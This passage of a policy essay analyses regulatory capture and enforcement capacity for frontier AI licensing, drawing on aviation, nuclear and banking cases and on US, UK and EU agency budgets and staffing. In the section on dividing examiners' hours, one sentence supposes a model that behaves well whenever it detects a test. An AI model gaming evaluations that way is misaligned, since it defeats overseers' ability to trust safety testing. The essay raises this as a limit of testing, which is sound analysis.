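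Strict licensing makes the whole value of a launch depend on one decision. Regulators could lower the stakes by approving a model in stages, first for a few vetted customers and then for everyone, so that a company wouldn't stand to gain a billion dollars by suppressing a single finding. This wouldn't work for models with published weights, which become available to everyone at once.

The model also shows why a weak agency is easier to capture. Laffont and Tirole treat *p*, the chance that the agency finds the truth, as dependent on its budget. An agency that should find the truth nine times in ten can't keep reporting that it found nothing without arousing suspicion. If it would find the truth only three times in ten, a suppressed result looks like an honest failure. Tests of frontier models are probably closer to the second case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says capture is more likely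 where innovation is rapid, information is unequal and resources are concentrated, and all three conditions hold for frontier AI.

The model covers monopoly pricing and does not deal directly with safety. It also assumes that Congress wants what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is "clearly an oversimplification".

### Regulators who think like the industry

The law professor James Kwak developed the idea of cultural capture to explain why American financial regulators were so lenient with banks before 2008. On his account, officials can sincerely adopt an industry's view of the world even if nobody offers them anything. They are more likely to do so when they see the industry's people as part of their own group, when those people have higher status, and when both move in the same social circles. An official who admires the best researchers in a field tends to find their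 arguments convincing.

Cultural capture is the hardest of the three accounts to test because it looks almost exactly like honest persuasion. If an examiner spends a week with a company's scientists and then decides that a biological risk is exaggerated, the scientists may have been right. One could check whether the examiner changes position as readily when equally good evidence comes from outside the industry, but it would take many decisions to establish a difference.

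### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railways' point of view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected the railways to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

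They make a similar objection to a study of cotton dust rules in American factories. Large firms stopped opposing the rules once they had paid to comply, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms now valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. That may be so, but laws also last because the American system makes them hard to change, or because the public likes them.

Carpenter and Moss use "capture" only for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, an analyst must give a defensible account of what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and that the industry tried to cause the shift and could plausibly have done so. They distinguish *weak capture*, in which the industry has made regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation,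 from *strong capture*, in which the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced the agency.

Independent retests could supply much of the evidence of weak capture in AI licensing if they showed that the regulator kept approving models that failed a fair test and that the companies had worked to bring this about. Strong capture is harder to show because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without licensing. Without that estimate, evidence that companies influenced a licensing agency does not show that the country should have no such agency.

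### Easy approval and closed entry

Capture can make approval too easy for established companies or entry too hard for everyone else. Stigler wrote mostly about barriers to entry. Of the two, only easy approval directly raises catastrophic risk, because weaker tests or a regulator that finds reasons not to refuse a license can let a dangerous model through.

Keeping newcomers out is unfair to them, raises prices and slows useful work. It may also lower the danger, since a regulator can examine three applicants more thoroughly than thirty. But the licensed companies grow richer and better connected, which makes easy approval more likely later on. If one of them is the only supplier of a system the government uses, refusing it a licence becomes very awkward. Unlicensed developers may also move abroad or publish weights where the licence doesn't apply, and the regulator will then know less about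 them than before.

A start-up that cannot get a licence has good reason to protest, but nobody protests when an incumbent gets one too easily, because the company is content and the people at risk don't know about it. A regulator who relies only on complaints will therefore hear mostly about start-ups being shut out, which is the less dangerous problem.

### The evidence on AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts that January and February. The experts came from Congress, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

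| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding what the debate is about) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing what officials get to know | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the worry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. These answers are some evidence against explaining AI policy by Stigler's theory alone. No one suggested that officials identified with AI companies the way Kwak described in finance, though one expert described elected officials who wanted to be close to a glamorous chief executive.

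One former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know them better and can produce more of them. It is like disputing a military plan with generals using the generals' own statistics. This applies directly to licensing, because licence decisions would be largely about technical details.

The interviews used a small, non-random sample, and the number of experts who mention a channel doesn't measure how well it works. No general-purpose AI rules were being enforced at the time, so the experts could say little about a working agency. Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that companies had captured American AI policy, and most of the experts did not think they had.

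Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, instead drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers in a private discussion group had supplied 25 of the articles. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between late 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit. Two people read every article and found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Only 11 articles had none.

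The figure of 249 is less informative than it sounds. On their first reading, the two annotators named exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and none of the same mechanisms in 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which may have nothing to do with controlling a regulator. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles, as lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those from the discussion group but in 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes beyond their data.

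The study's evidence on staff movement requires the least interpretation. Birhane and colleagues counted ten high-profile instances of people moving between government and industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials held a stake in a company while in office. The French case is Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues, he then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements of the EU's AI Act. They also mention a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who left for a policy job at Microsoft. Companies have also paid for technical posts in congressional offices, so some staff move there without changing employer.

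The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. That year, 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered were with industry. Birhane and colleagues report that a newer political fund, whose backers include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

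All this shows that companies tried to influence policy. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture also requires that policy changed as a result and that the public was worse off. Some influence is useful, because a regulator who refused to talk to AI companies would understand their models less well and might write rules that did nothing for safety.

### Capture as a slogan

People who oppose regulation of any kind also talk about capture. Carpenter and Moss found that loose accusations of capture often come with a demand to abolish the agency rather than repair it. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture in AI, which come from companies that would gain from having no rules. They cite research on Boston, where the charge that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped ride-hailing companies win looser rules for themselves.

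The capture argument can be right even when the person making it has an interest in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because frontier companies could gain power over it. It also warns that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might use the regulator to protect their own work from AI. But private regulators can be captured too. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which favours licensed private regulators competing for AI companies' business, concedes that they might help their customers cheat on the government's goals. So the risk of capture is a reason to compare institutions carefully, but it doesn't by itself favour having none.

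### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft makers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before they can sell a new design. For decades, the FAA has let company employees do much of the checking on its behalf. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. The final version acted on readings from a single sensor. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised customers that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX, and had agreed to discount each Southwest Airlines aircraft by $1 million if they did need it.

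The most detailed account is the final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, which its Democratic majority staff published in September 2020. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. Minutes from 2013 record a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and more training. In 2016 the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who made that decision did not know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful. The committee also found that FAA managers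 had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions, including the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people, and American authorities grounded the MAX until November 2020.

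In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency hides what it knows from Congress. Here the concealment happened one level lower, among company employees who acted for the regulator, and the FAA often did not know what it was missing. Parts of the case therefore look more like deception than capture. The overruling of the specialists is better evidence of capture. The inquiries did not agree on how much the delegation system itself was to blame. An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue.

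For AI, the nearest equivalent to delegation is for an agency to rely on tests that developers run on their own models. Even an excellent safety team may be under pressure from managers who want to launch by a set date.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi all had licences. In February 2011 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) cleared the oldest of them to run for another ten years. On 11 March an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

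In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. According to the commission, TEPCO and the nuclear regulator, NISA, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant was designed for could cut off all power. NISA did not make TEPCO act on this. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, whose defences assumed less than six. It gave NISA that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

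Earlier still, a second regulatory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why such preparation was unnecessary. NISA also learned of precautions that the United States had ordered after the attacks of September 2001, but did not pass them on to the operators. The parliamentary commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

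Each account of capture explains part of this. The companies knew so much more than the regulators that the commission described their relationship as reversed. Regulators had publicly committed themselves to the belief that the plants were safe, so adding a requirement would have meant admitting they had been wrong. NISA was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it resisted them through the industry's lobby group.

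The reform that followed was close to what Carpenter and Moss prescribe for strong capture. Japan abolished NISA and in 2012 created a new regulator outside the economy ministry, with tougher standards that existing reactors also had to meet. In November 2024 the new regulator formally rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga.

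### Does capture cancel the protection?

Both disasters happened under a licence, but that doesn't show that the licence was useless, because a captured regime may still give some protection. Using the invented figures from the five steps, an uncaptured gate stops about 45 per cent of dangerous models. It would stop fewer if capture halved the chance of a refusal, and fewer still if capture also weakened the tests.

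| Condition of the gate | Tests find the danger | Regulator refuses | Dangerous models stopped | Rise in dangerous models that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaptured | 0.7 | 0.8 | 45% | 83% |
| Reluctant to refuse | 0.7 | 0.4 | 23% | 29% |
| Reluctant, with weaker tests | 0.5 | 0.4 | 16% | 19% |

The last column allows for *false assurance*, confidence in a regime beyond the protection that it gives, which leads others to take less care. If the gate stops a share *s* of dangerous models, but companies grow careless and produce a fraction *x* more of them, the public is worse off than with no gate when

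x > s / (1 − s)

A well-run licensing regime can still do net good despite a great deal of carelessness, but a badly captured one does net harm if the number of dangerous models rises by only a fifth. At that point weak capture has become strong capture. Capture and false assurance therefore make each other worse. A rubber stamp could do a lot of damage if insurers, customers and other governments trust it, but may do little if everybody recognises it for what it is.

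Aviation has the longest record of licensing that is open to industry influence. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, even though the later period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. American certification relied on company employees throughout, so whatever harm that delegation did, it did not prevent the improvement.

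Nobody can isolate how much of this the licence achieved, because there is no group of countries with modern aviation and no certification to compare with. Over the same decades engines became more reliable, cockpits gained collision warnings, crews trained in better simulators, and investigators published the causes of each crash. Airlines also lose customers when their aircraft crash. The record does rule out the strongest claim, that industry influence over a licence makes an activity as dangerous as it would be without a licence. It doesn't show that the same would hold for AI. Aviation became safe largely by learning from accidents that each killed a few hundred people at most, and authorities could ground the MAX within days of the second crash. After a catastrophic AI release, there might be no chance to learn from the accident and no way to withdraw the model.

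### Remedies

**Rotation.** An agency can move examiners between companies before they grow too close to any one of them. Klaus Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairing officials with new partners each round reduced bribery considerably. Favours depend on trust, which takes repeated dealings to build. But examiners who keep moving also learn less about each company, and that matters more with AI models than with most products. Rotation can also do harm when it sends staff to a body that promotes the industry. Staff at NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator, moved back and forth within the economy ministry, where promoting nuclear power was a way to advance. Staff at the agency that replaced NISA are under a rule against returning to the ministry.

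**Cooling-off periods** forbid officials to join a company they have regulated until some time has passed. The danger that officials will favor future employers is real in at least one setting. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for private practice had on the whole been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill. Laffont and Tirole note that the restrictions have drawbacks where expertise is scarce, and cite the view that such laws are nearly impossible to enforce except against flagrant violations. An AI regulator with a long ban and a civil-service salary might struggle to hire anyone able to interpret the tests, so a short ban with a higher salary seems better.

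If examiners compare developers by asking them all the same questions in the same month, a company that conceals a result has to explain why its answers differ from its rivals'. The method also makes favouritism visible within the agency. Its effect on AI regulation is unknown. Because it detects only differences between companies, it misses any mistake they all share, such as the banks' misjudgement of house prices before 2008.

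A second agency can expose the leniency of the first, and the evidence for this is unusually good. Many American banks are examined by state and federal regulators in turn, on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compared the two on the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded them about twice as often. It matters that the banks could not choose their examiner, because when companies can pick their regulator, agencies funded by fees have a reason to compete by being lenient. For frontier models, British and American testers could take turns to lead, or each could retest a random sample of the other's approvals.

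**Outside review.** In an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories' pollution auditors were paid from a central pool and assigned to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Public hearings are a weaker form of review. Laffont and Tirole, in a companion paper on regulatory institutions, show that a hearing can correct a regulator who sides with industry, but how far it does so depends on how effective the participating watchdog groups are. In AI, such groups would need access to the model and enough computing power to test it. Many academic labs with those resources got them from the industry, so Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding.

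Publishing a regulator's decisions shows others when to be sceptical, though it can't stop a determined agency. In 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted on whether a trial showed that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency approved the drug the next year anyway, and because the vote was public, everyone could see that it had gone against its advisers. Three of them resigned, and Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. But the approval stood, which supports the view of most experts in Wei and colleagues' study, who doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. An AI regulator should at least publish whether its technical staff recommended approval and who, if anyone, overruled them.

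None of the six measures does much about cultural capture, which many of the experts thought intractable, though recruiting examiners from varied backgrounds may help a little. The case is strongest for overlapping examination and for reviewers who are assigned and paid independently, because both have improved decisions or exposed lenient ones in real institutions. Both also lose less talent than long employment bans do.

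### Pressure from politicians

A regulator can be independent of every company and still approve a dangerous model because a minister wants it approved. The minister may believe that the country is in a race with China, or want good economic news before an election. If industry has persuaded the minister, this is indirect capture, but politicians can also reach the same position on their own. Birhane and colleagues count a government's adoption of industry arguments as a mechanism of capture, but their study cannot show whether companies persuaded those governments. The study also reports that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies.

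Congress and companies have different tools for influencing an agency. According to Laffont and Tirole, Congress can abolish an agency that displeases it, reorganise it, narrow its jurisdiction, cut its budget or hold embarrassing hearings. Congress can also change the rules, as it did in October 2018, three weeks before the Lion Air crash, when it passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers.

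Political pressure can also lead a regulator to refuse a licence. An official who can block the launch of a billion-dollar product can punish a company whose executives have criticised the government, or demand favours in return for approval. Companies would then have reason to please politicians instead of making their models safe, and the public would have no reason to trust a refusal. Capture by industry never leads to refusal for the favoured firm, so a regulator who looks only for excessive leniency will miss this kind of abuse.

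Rotation and cooling-off periods do nothing about this. Fixed terms for the agency's head would help, as would a budget that does not depend on politicians' goodwill each year. Making the agency completely independent of elected government would go too far, because decisions about national security belong to people whom voters can remove. Britain has a useful compromise for public spending, where a senior official who objects to a minister's decision can demand a written instruction, which the government normally publishes. The minister still decides, but must do so openly. A similar rule would suit any testing body close to a head of government, including CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's renamed testing centre, which has a reporting line to the White House.

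## What enforcement takes in staff, access and penalties

An honest regulator can still let a dangerous model through if nobody on its staff has time to examine it. Enforcing a licence takes staff, money, access, legal power, speed and computing power for the tests. More of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. For example, a hundred excellent testers with no right of access see only what companies choose to show them.

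Examiners with only a customer's access to a model can see what its safeguards block, but not what it could do without them. To test for biological risk, they need a version that hasn't learned to refuse, because otherwise they can't tell a refusal from a lack of knowledge. They may also want the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, and the company's unpublished safety tests. Someone must also supply enough computing power to run the model many times, since it might complete a long hacking task only once in fifty attempts. If the company hosts the model, examiners usually run these tests on the company's own machines, where its engineers can see what they are asking.

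### What the existing bodies have

CAISSI, the American testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). It received the same amount in each of the two fiscal years before 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from mid-2026, put the centre's funds for the year at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million federal loan. On that basis, the British institute has almost six times the money, and it has more than three times the staff. Transformer rates the American centre's technical talent highly but notes that neither the AI companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to it.

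Britain's AI Security Institute lists £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing power. Mint's *AI oversight* gave the same funding figure in September 2026. In its October budget, the government promised the institute another £120 million, though AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* doesn't say over how many years. The budget also set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

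The British institute's extra money seems to help it find more weaknesses. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's and Anthropic's mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is only suggestive, since companies decide what to put in those documents, and in June the White House had stopped the American centre from publishing its own assessments. Neither body can fine a company or compel it to hand over a model.

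Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office can also interview a company's staff and cut the company off from the European market. The office usually starts with a written request for information, and if the answer is inadequate it can then evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It sent its first requests within four weeks of gaining these powers, on 29 August according to Mondaq or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

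The AI Office is short of staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that, before the powers took effect, the European Commission told Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people on 28 July. AP reported a few days later that the office was adding 38. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times article from late September that still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit. The recruits may not have arrived, they may have joined other parts of the office, or AP may have been describing the existing team.

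| Body | Money | Staff | Can it compel access to a model? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10m a year (November 2026), plus a loan | Less than a third of the British institute's (mid-2026) | No | None |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66m a year (September 2026), plus £120m promised in October | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | No | None |
| AI Office (EU) | €46.5m (2025) | More than 140, about 40 of them on AI safety (2026) | Yes, since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

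The European budget figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

The American state bodies are harder to compare because figures for the staff and money they devote to frontier AI are hard to find. California leaves enforcement to its attorney general, whose office has many other duties, and caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois requires outside audits, so the state needs fewer examiners of its own, but it still needs someone who can judge the quality of those audits.

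### How banks and nuclear plants compare

Frontier AI has far fewer examiners than other industries in which a failure can do enormous damage. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups, or 120 to 160 in all. Each team worked continuously on one group, reading its internal reports and questioning its managers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors, normally at least two, at each of the country's 54 nuclear power plants, where they can inspect equipment in person.

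If AI supervision were staffed as densely as bank supervision, five frontier developers would need 75 to 100 examiners, about twice as many people as the EU's safety unit has to cover all the developers in its market. A researcher quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* in August 2026 thought that supervising the most capable models would probably take more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 across the AI Office's safety and compliance units.

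The comparison with banks could overstate or understate what AI enforcement requires. Examiners have many more businesses to follow at a large bank than at an AI company with a handful of models. But bank examiners start with audited accounts and agreed measures of risk, and nuclear inspectors have decades of engineering data, whereas AI examiners are still inventing the tests they apply.

### Examining many models or examining them well

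An agency with a fixed staff has to choose between covering more models and examining each one for longer. Suppose it employs eight evaluators who each work 1,500 hours a year, which gives it 12,000 hours. Suppose also that *h* hours spent on a dangerous model reveal the danger with probability

P(found) = 1 − exp(−0.002*h*)

Each extra hour then removes 0.2 per cent of the remaining chance of missing the danger, so the first hours reduce it the most. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the choice works, not to estimate how good any real agency is.

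| Rule | Models examined a year | Hours per model | Chance of finding a danger | Share of all danger found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 12 | 1,000 | 86% | 78% |
| Wide | 60 | 200 | 33% | 33% |

The last column assumes that the twelve most capable models account for 90 per cent of the danger, so under the narrow rule the agency finds 86 per cent of that 90 per cent. The wide rule covers all sixty models on paper, but under it the agency finds less than half as much of the danger. The agency would find more under the wide rule only if the top twelve accounted for less than about 38 per cent of the danger. It would need 40 evaluators instead of eight to examine all sixty models for 1,000 hours each.

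The wide rule does badly because it makes officials spend the same time on every model. If the law covered all sixty but let officials choose where to spend their time, they could give all 12,000 hours to the twelve models most likely to be dangerous and find the same 78 per cent. With these numbers, they shouldn't spend any time on the other 48 until they have given each of the top twelve nearly 1,800 hours, which would take more than 14 evaluators. A law can therefore cover many models without dividing examiners' time among all of them, provided it gives officials the power to examine any model rather than a duty to examine every one.

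This conclusion depends on officials knowing which twelve matter, and nobody knows that reliably. If developers learn that officials rarely look at the other 48, the danger may move there. Caputo asks how the AI Office would divide its scarce resources if many more companies reached the frontier. The top twelve would then account for a smaller share of the danger.

The formula also implies that enough hours of testing will find anything, but a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass however long officials kept testing. It treats evaluators as interchangeable, though a specialist in cyberattacks can't judge advice about pathogens. And it counts the hours available in a year, when the number of days is often what matters. All eight evaluators working on one model would need more than three weeks to put in 1,000 hours. The eight models released in mid-November 2026 would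 have taken two thirds of the agency's hours for the year.

The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since it opened in late 2023, or roughly a dozen a year, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British department responsible for it. Many of the institute's 100 or so technical staff do research instead of testing, but eight people would probably still struggle to examine twelve models thoroughly.

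### When breaking the rules pays

A company that cares only about money gains by complying when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that it is caught and punished, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what it gains from the breach. Consider a developer with $60 billion in annual turnover. The largest fine under the EU's AI Act would be 3 per cent of that, or $1.8 billion, which sounds frightening. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the expected fine is $360 million. The developer takes in that much in about two days.

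Suppose that skipping a required test lets the developer launch a month early, and that the new model brings in $500 million a month. The breach would be profitable, at least if we count revenue and ignore costs, until the chance of punishment rose to about 28 per cent. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, even certain punishment would cost this developer less than nine minutes of its total revenue, though a prosecutor might be able to count several violations. The $1 million a day in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would take about 0.6 per cent of its total daily revenue, which it could treat as a modest fee.

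Companies have other reasons to comply, such as keeping their customers' trust and getting their next model approved. The calculation matters most for a company that believes it is in a race. If launching first could win it a lasting lead, *G* may be many times one month's revenue.

Staffing affects *p* directly, because an agency that can inspect very little will catch few violations. Insiders can raise *p* more cheaply than examiners can. AP reports that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who saw a test result disappear could tell the office more than it would learn from a month of inspection.

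But *p* also depends on whether officials are willing to punish the breaches they find. If they discover half of all breaches and fine 40 per cent of those, *p* is the same 20 per cent. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter from researchers and civil-society groups urging the Commission to use its penalties, arguing that the regime's credibility depended on it. The Commission has a reason to hesitate, because when it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price." Companies know that a large AI fine would probably bring a similar threat.

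### Harm that no company could pay for

Larger damages add no deterrence once the harm exceeds what a company owns, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, a catastrophe would do $50 trillion of damage, and a precaution would cut its probability by 0.01 percentage points. The precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected harm but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $50 million.

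| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | What the precaution is worth to them |
|---|---|---|
| The public | $50 trillion | $5 billion |
| The developer | $500 billion | $50 million |
| A start-up with $200 million in assets | $200 million | $20,000 |

If the precaution costs $1 billion, a developer thinking only of its own losses should refuse it, even though the public should want it. Raising the damages to $100 trillion wouldn't change that decision, because a court couldn't collect the money. The problem is worst for small developers, which are also the most likely to fall outside a rule based on revenue or computing power. This assumes that courts would still be working normally after such an event.

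A fine for skipping the precaution avoids part of the difficulty, because officials can impose it before anyone is hurt and set it at an amount the company can pay. If the company has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, a fine of just over $5 billion would make taking the $1 billion precaution cheaper, on average, than skipping it. That fine is about 8 per cent of this developer's turnover and well above the European maximum. A legislature could raise the cap to allow it, but the fine would work only for precautions that the legislature can specify and officials can check.

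*Stop orders* do more than fines because they can prevent the harm. If all its sales stopped, the developer with $60 billion in annual revenue would lose as much in eleven days as it would from the largest European fine. But stopping a widely used model also hurts the hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on it, which makes officials slow to act on uncertain evidence. An order also has no effect on weights that the company has already published.

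Compulsory insurance gives insurers a financial stake in a company's safety, so they will ask about security and testing and may charge careless companies more. But insurers also have limited assets, and they have no claims history from which to price a catastrophe. American nuclear operators carry private cover and must contribute to a joint pool if any plant has a serious accident. The cover and the pool together came to about $16 billion in 2024, and the law limits the industry's liability beyond that. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then close to $190 billion. Insurance for AI would probably improve ordinary security and pay for moderate accidents, but the public would still bear the largest losses.

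Personal liability puts the penalty on the people who make the decision. Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to name a senior manager responsible for each important area, and can fine or ban one who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. An AI law could similarly require companies to name the executive who approves a release. An executive who isn't deterred by a fine on the company may be deterred by the risk of losing a career. This penalty doesn't grow with the harm either, since a ban is the same whether a thousand people die or a million. Staff may also learn to keep their doubts out of writing, which would make the examiners' job harder.

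### Can the capacity be bought?

Supporters of licensing can reply that the shortage is a matter of money, which AI companies have plenty of. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to put CAISSI on a permanent legal footing, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre would need closer to $100 million a year, rather than the $20 million in his bill, FedScoop reported. If five developers split the $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million in fees. The developer that takes in $60 billion a year makes that much in about three hours, so the companies could afford it.

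Turning the money into qualified staff is harder. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that people who can test models can easily earn more in private companies. Dagens PS attributes the AI Office's slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales, and Transformer found that at least two of the office's staff had left for the British institute in 2025. Fees would solve this only if the law also let the agency pay well above civil-service rates. Kratsios suggested that experts could come for "tours of duty", which might fill posts sooner but would also staff the agency with people who expect to return to the industry.

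**Industry fees.** Banks and nuclear operators pay for much of their own supervision, so fees are compatible with a serious regulator. The danger is that companies get concessions in return. American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and in exchange the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data. An AI agency could reduce the pressure by charging all companies a levy on turnover, at a rate set by the legislature, whether or not they applied for anything. A fee for each approval would be the worst design, because the agency would lose income when it refused a model.

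Payment in kind creates a closer dependence. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have committed £200 million in credits for their own models to Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory, twice what the government is putting in, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The laboratory is a research body and won't license anyone, so the arrangement may be sensible. But if a regulator relied on such credits to run its tests, a company could withdraw them when the tests became awkward for it.

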